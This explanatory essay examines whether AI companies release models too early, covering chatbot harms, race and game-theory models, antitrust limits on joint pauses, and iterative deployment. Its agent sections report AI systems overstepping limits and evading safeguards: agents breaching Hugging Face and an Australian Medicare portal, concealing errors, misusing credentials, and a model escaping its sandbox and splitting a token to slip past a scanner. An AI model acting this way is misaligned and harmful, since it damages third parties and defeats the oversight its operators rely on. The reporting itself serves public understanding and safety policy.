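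OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a court filing in November 2025, it argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit was filed.

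The case hasn't been decided. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and pause them until a trial judge was assigned. The families have since gone to court in San Francisco, but KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes them as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

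Even if the family proves all its allegations, the hurried week in May 2024 would explain only part of what happened. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and in that time OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and could have tested long conversations about suicide at any point. A fault that lasts that long has more to do with the company's priorities than with one launch date. The flattering update can't have contributed, since OpenAI released it two weeks after his death. The family's best argument about haste is that OpenAI released an inadequately tested product to millions of people and never went back to do the missing tests. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, so this case may eventually produce better evidence than any of the press reports.

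### Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, made it easy for users to edit any posted picture with Grok. People soon asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

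xAI knew about the risk. In August 2025, when it launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode, a journalist at the Verge found that the tool made topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Campaigners, including a watchdog called the Midas Project, warned that the technology would become a way to undress people without their consent. It's not clear what testing xAI did before it added the editing feature to X, and the company had already published no safety report when it launched Grok 4.

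xAI's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found weeks later that Grok still often made sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects hadn't consented.

Regulators acted more quickly than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations in mid-January, and the European Commission followed on January 26. The Commission's inquiry is the most relevant to whether the release was rushed, because the Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them in the EU, as European law requires for changes of this size.

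Even if X cut its preparation short by skipping that assessment, haste is a poor explanation for the harm. xAI had had four months of public warnings, and blocking requests to undress strangers is a well-understood safeguard that other companies had already built. Musk had long marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. xAI seems to have chosen a permissive product, and would probably have launched the same one if it had waited another month. This looks less like a rushed launch than the other chatbot cases do, and closer to recklessness in the legal sense.

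### OpenAI's agents, 2026

Bing, GPT-4o and Grok were all available to the public when they caused trouble. The agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 mostly happened during training or testing, and many involved models the company hadn't released.

The breach of Hugging Face in July is the most serious of these. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, played a smaller part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found about 700 agents took part.

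The damage was fairly small for an attack on that scale. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no evidence of tampering with its public models. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also got into accounts on four other public services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents took full control of one of the company's own research clusters, but that the breach didn't affect customer data.

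OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' role, which it disclosed publicly on July 21.

One OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of what that team had seen, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations within days. OpenAI monitored many models' chains of thought at the time, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

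The quick restart was probably hasty to some extent, but OpenAI blames poor communication and missing safeguards, and no outsider has shown that a launch date drove the decision. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), Yoshua Bengio thinks the cause goes back to training, where automated graders may have rewarded successful cheating. If Bengio is right, a slower evaluation would have delayed the breach without removing its cause.

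OpenAI paused some training and tightened its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, more access than outsiders usually get after an AI incident, but asked them to examine only the week of July 7 to 13.

#### The Australian Medicare breach

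On June 19, Australian time, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. It retrieved some data that wasn't public. The government said the agent hadn't accessed personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the material "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

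The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters on September 24 that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the notification from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It did not tell Services Australia until September 10, when it used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

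The Australian government was to blame for some of that delay, but OpenAI was responsible for the 83 days between the breach and the email. It knew what had happened for at least the last 29 of those days. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government set up a taskforce, and an inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

#### The other disclosures

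OpenAI introduced a formal system for reporting such cases in September. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the first six involved unreleased models that had, among other things, concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online. By mid-October the company had listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes several. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on June 26, and OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September.

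Whether the public learned of these incidents has depended heavily on whether the company chose to disclose them. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them says the company refused to answer. No US law requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived.

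Other companies' models have done similar things. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in its own tests in which agents may have gone beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. (OpenAI's list also has 19 events, by coincidence.) OpenAI says that two of the institute's events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. According to 80,000 Hours, by May 2026 METR had catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, including one in which an Anthropic model escaped from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

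#### Why a later launch wouldn't have prevented these

A company that keeps a model in the laboratory for another six months will spend much of that time running it, often with its safeguards off so that testers can see what it can do. The model behind the Hugging Face breach was being run this way, without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same evaluation and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, so the unreleased version was more dangerous in this respect.

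This doesn't mean companies should release models sooner. A public model reaches far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and a model that can break into Hugging Face during a test could do much more harm in their hands. But the safety of a longer testing period depends on how secure the test environment is, so critics who want companies to delay launches should also want them to isolate and monitor the models they hold back. If companies don't, the public is less likely to notice, because it may not know the models exist.

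### How much can a list of failures show?

All these cases are known because something went wrong. They are useful for learning how releases fail, but they give almost no basis for estimating how much haste raises the risk. Suppose companies rush 40 out of 50 launches, and one launch in ten goes badly, rushed or not. About five launches will fail, four of them rushed. A critic who looks only at the failures will conclude that rushing is dangerous, even though it makes no difference in this example.

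A better assessment would compare hurried and patient launches, including the ones that went well, which almost nobody studies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. o3 rarely appears in lists of rushed releases because it caused no scandal comparable to GPT-4o's, although its testing period may have been as short as GPT-4o's. Such lists also leave out launches that companies cancel, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

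The list also depends on which companies record and publish incidents. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies with no entries don't necessarily have better-behaved agents. OpenAI looks worse than most of its competitors partly because it reviewed billions of past runs and published some of what it found.

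These gaps can also make a quick release look safer than it was, because some harms take a long time to surface. The Raines sued more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI found several of its agent incidents only by searching old records.

These cases suggest that companies sometimes launch products, or carry on testing them, despite warnings they should have followed up. Bing and GPT-4o also show that competitors' schedules can influence a launch date. But none of the cases shows that a few more weeks of the same testing would have prevented serious harm. The extra weeks may well have done so for some releases, and researchers could begin to investigate this if companies published how long they tested each model, including the ones that caused no trouble.

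## Does competition make companies release too early, and can rivals agree to slow down?

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced a rival, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference, so competition clearly affects launch dates. It's harder to tell whether competition also makes companies take risks they would otherwise avoid. Theorists have worked out how it could, and their models help explain why companies that say they dislike the race stay in it.

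### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

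A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and success is worth 1 to the winner. A losing team gets 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by dropping precautions.

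Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

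s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams settle at a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If those five teams disliked one another half as much, they would settle at 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

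More surprisingly, the teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

A team that knows it is weak has good reason to gamble. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to gamble too, but a leader with a big enough lead can be careful.

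Extra rivals usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and a single disaster that ruins everything, while real companies release one product after another and usually survive a bad launch. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although finding a fault early may save time. The model is most useful for showing the direction of the pressures, and that teams can take large risks even if each would rather avoid a disaster.

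### A game for two companies

A simpler game describes a product launch better. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it takes customers from its rival and earns 8, while the rival earns 2. If both rush, neither gets ahead, both sell a worse product, and each earns 3.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
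| **A tests** | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A rushes** | A 8, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

If A expects B to test, A earns 8 by rushing and only 5 by testing. If A expects B to rush, A earns 3 by rushing and 2 by testing. So A rushes whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both earn 3, when both would have earned 5 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is greedy or careless.

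Now suppose that any company that rushes pays a penalty of 4. Against a rival that tests, rushing now earns 4, which is less than the 5 from testing. Against a rival that rushes, rushing earns −1, which is less than the 2 from testing. So both companies test, and neither pays the penalty.

A smaller penalty may fail. If it were 2, a company would still rush if its rival tested, earning 6 instead of 5, but it would test if its rival rushed, so probably one company would rush and the other would test. The penalty also has to be likely. If rushed launches escape punishment half the time, it must be 8 to deter companies as well as a certain penalty of 4 would. A court or a regulator could impose the penalty, and customers can too, by leaving.

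Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used a general version of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They found that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain little by cheating, and lose little by being the only careful one. Cooperation is also more likely if companies gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is.

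In the original game, trusting a rival to test doesn't change a company's best choice, because rushing earns more even when the rival is certain to test. But suppose bad publicity cuts the earnings of a company that rushes alone from 8 to 4. If p is the probability that the rival tests, testing earns 5p + 2(1 − p) and rushing earns 4p + 3(1 − p). Testing earns more when p is above one half, so a believable promise from a rival can change what a company does. Companies also compete repeatedly, which gives them a chance to build trust and to retaliate against rivals that cheat.

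### When do markets reward safety?

Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't compete by skipping clinical trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and buyers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In general, markets reward safety when buyers can tell how safe a product is and the seller pays for the harm it causes.

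AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can't judge the safety of a neural network by inspecting it, and its developer may not be able to either. A model can also harm people who have never used it, such as patients in a hospital that someone attacks with its help. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay, so the company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but those failures would harm other people first.

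Being first is not always an advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A company that enters the market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, in which case the 8 in the game is too high. But AI advances so fast that a company that waits can fall far behind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, a company that holds back a leading model for four months may launch it against rival models that can handle tasks twice as long.

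### Have companies cut corners to keep up?

The most direct evidence concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper linked the shorter evaluations to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

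Both explanations are probably partly right. A company that releases models more often can reuse many of its tests, and each model differs less from the last. The drop in testing time, from six months for GPT-4 to under a week for some testers of o3, therefore exaggerates how much checking has been lost. But automation doesn't replace two months of experts trying things nobody had thought to test for.

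A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy has some logic, because holding back a dangerous model prevents less harm if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But it also means one careless company can lower the standard for another.

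Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Felstead reports that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

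Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its new policy, which is strong evidence that competition weakens companies' promises. It is weaker evidence that competition causes early releases, since nobody has shown that the policy led Anthropic to launch a particular model sooner or test it less.

Insiders describe the same pressure in terms of money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), a September Axios article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they could justify only if they kept improving their models. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Axios that he didn't believe companies could scale AI safely. He said employees still invited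 him to give talks, and that people at the companies kept asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, disagreed. He told Axios he thought people could work out how to scale the models safely, partly by using open ones. Kokotajlo's account shows that employees feel torn, but not that their employers skip tests.

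### What holds companies back?

A bad launch can damage a company's reputation, as xAI found after Grok 4, and a disaster could damage the whole industry's. John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that such a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. Each company therefore has a good reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would bear part of the backlash.

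Business customers can be more demanding than the general public. A bank can try a model on its own data, write conditions into the contract and switch suppliers if an agent leaks its records. But it has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. The bank may also switch to an open-weight model. Mills reports that the leading companies have to stop customers from moving to these models, which can be cheaper to run and which some people consider safer.

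Companies do hold back launches. OpenAI delayed Astra and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In the two-company game, the careful company loses customers, but OpenAI seems to have had too much demand. About a week after Astra's launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for the model was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company with a very good model may therefore lose far fewer customers from a short delay than the game suggests, though it would presumably lose more if a rival had an equally good model ready.

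### Slower release and slower development

Companies can slow release by keeping a finished model from the public for longer. They can also slow development by taking longer to make their models more capable, for instance by pausing training or giving more of their computing power to safety research.

Releasing a model more slowly gives a company more time to test it and improve its safeguards. But the company can use the model internally in the meantime, perhaps to help build the next one. An unreleased model can also do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Slower development addresses that danger more directly, though a company that develops slowly could still launch each model after a weekend of testing. The public argument in late 2026 was mostly about the pace of development.

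### The calls for a joint slowdown

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face breach, which alarmed him. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

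Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he now thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

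Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that companies could keep training models, as long as they took enough time to make each one safe and outside evaluators confirmed that they had.

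At a staff meeting, Sam Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui reports. He and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman added that pacing was not the same as stopping and that OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress, Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. Their agreement committed them to little, since nobody had yet said how much slower the companies should go.

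#### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gets a low score if it gave a high probability to the words that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on prediction underlies most advances in AI.

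OpenAI also published its own models' scores for the first time. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores are logarithms, so they can be below 1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go past an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

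The scores are not directly comparable between companies. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total score of 80. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens averages 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 125 averages 0.64 and appears well past Pachocki's window. Companies could fix this by scoring the same passages per character, as long as nobody trained on those passages.

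Perplexity mainly measures the first stage of training, and that limitation would be harder to fix. The reinforcement learning that follows can greatly change what a model does, and Yoshua Bengio suspects it taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. Pachocki proposes using other measurements too, but he hasn't decided which ones.

Publishing the scores has another drawback, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI is giving competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. In the two-company game, each company instead needs to know whether its rival is testing properly. An inspector who had to keep technical secrets could in principle tell them this without revealing who was ahead.

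Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broadened the proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for changing limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

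Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair so far, because nobody has set a limit that a company could break. But the lack of a number now may not mean there will never be one, since rivals would have to negotiate it and OpenAI couldn't sensibly impose it on them.

### Would an agreement be legal?

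Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among these, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a joint pause looks very much like one.

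The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but companies can't count on that. A company that judged this wrongly could face years of litigation and have to pay triple damages.

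The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, moderate if every company separately hires the same auditor, and high if the companies sign a contract. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

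A common standard for testing before release would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement on the pace of development. It might delay some launches, but each company could still build and sell any product that passed. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law.

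Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Much of their case rests on public statements by Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all agreed with Amodei on the day he published. None of the three men specified a limit or a date, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything definite.

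Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, Huamani reports. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

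It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies agreeing to slow down would be forming a cartel, because they could save a great deal of money and expensive common rules might keep newcomers out. But a real slowdown by the leaders would also give smaller rivals time to catch up, which a cartel would not usually want.

Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption but thought government guidance would help. The Justice Department and the FTC can already tell companies in advance how they view a proposed arrangement. Felstead also favours guidance, though he thinks legislation would be cleaner. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying it and could hardly be accused of conspiring. He considers legislation the least likely option in the near term.

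### Could rivals check on one another?

An agreement to slow releases would be easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has launched a model. But training happens inside data centres, so a company that promised to slow development could secretly carry on and gain a large advantage. In June, Anthropic said that a credible pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, Felstead reports.

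The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to solve part of this problem. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mills reports doubts that evaluators are independent enough, since some have close ties to the industry and share its funders. Their job is also getting harder as companies run thousands of agents at once and less of the models' reasoning is visible.

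Askell and colleagues describe two American schemes in which companies regulated themselves, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and punish companies that misbehave. If so, outside evaluators may also need a regulator's backing, but in September President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI.

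An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei believes the United States could keep its lead despite a coordinated slowdown. That depends on how large the lead is and how long the slowdown lasts. If foreign developers caught up, the American companies would have a strong reason to abandon the agreement.

### What happened to release schedules?

The calls for a slowdown had no obvious effect on releases in the following months. On November 18, Google launched its fourth model in seven weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. By early December, the companies had not announced a common limit.

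But the number of launches is weak evidence of whether companies did what Amodei asked. A company could slow development and still release often, in smaller steps, or it could stop releasing models and keep developing them at full speed in private. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and that this put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. Outsiders can't easily check how much difference the pause made, but they could at least see whether the models were improving more slowly if OpenAI kept publishing its perplexity scores with dates and its rivals published comparable ones.

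## What is the case for releasing early and learning from use?

Companies launch models quickly partly because their rivals do, but they also argue that early release makes AI safer. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to improve the safeguards on the next.

### Why OpenAI thinks release helps safety

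In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, researchers could learn little about AGI from earlier models, so the best they could do was practise being careful. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, today's model is similar enough to next year's that researchers can learn from its faults, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

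The case for releasing early starts from the premise that laboratory tests miss some problems that appear in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, but 100,000 users who hold one conversation each will probably encounter it about ten times. Users also behave differently from testers. Some are lonely or dishonest, and some connect the model to software that the testers have never heard of.

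These faults do less damage while models are weak. A company that released one model every five years would discover many new faults at once, in a far more capable system, with no experience of fixing them. With frequent small releases, it would discover them a few at a time.

Society also needs time to adapt. Teachers have to redesign exams, banks have to stop identifying customers by their voices, and legislators have to work out which rules they need. It's hard to prepare for a product that nobody outside the company has used. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, one speaker worried, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

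Although OpenAI argues for early release, it says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release a tool the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

OpenAI's best recent example of learning from use involves a model it hadn't released. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Staff had it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. But the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in, and published its result on GitHub. In another task, after a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token,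 the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The company then restored limited access.

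Iterative deployment worked very well here, but it happened inside the company. This is good evidence for letting people use a model under close supervision before launch, and much weaker evidence for letting the public use it early.

The episode also weakens OpenAI's claim that each model prepares the company for the next. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of the sandbox. A gradual increase in persistence produced a new kind of behaviour, which OpenAI's experience with the earlier models hadn't led it to test for. The company concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

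### Wildavsky and Collingridge

The idea that people become safer by taking small risks is much older than OpenAI. Its best-known defence is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm.

Wildavsky thought this rule would make people less safe. Nobody knows in advance where all the dangers are, and a society that refuses to experiment finds neither the dangers nor new protections. Harm and benefit often come from the same thing. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few, and a society that bans it to protect those few will lose many more to the disease. Experiments also produce knowledge and wealth, which help people recover from dangers that nobody foresaw. He called this ability to recover resilience,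 and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to prevent each danger beforehand.

Wildavsky still favoured prevention when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Some of AI's dangers fit that description, such as somebody asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Others are harder to foresee, and few people predicted that Bing's chatbot would tell a journalist to leave his wife. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports early release for some of a model's abilities and strict prevention for others.

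The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the 20th century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

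Supporters of early release can use Collingridge's dilemma to argue that companies should find out about the effects of AI while it is still easy to change. But people also come to depend on a technology once it is released. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, where teachers may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

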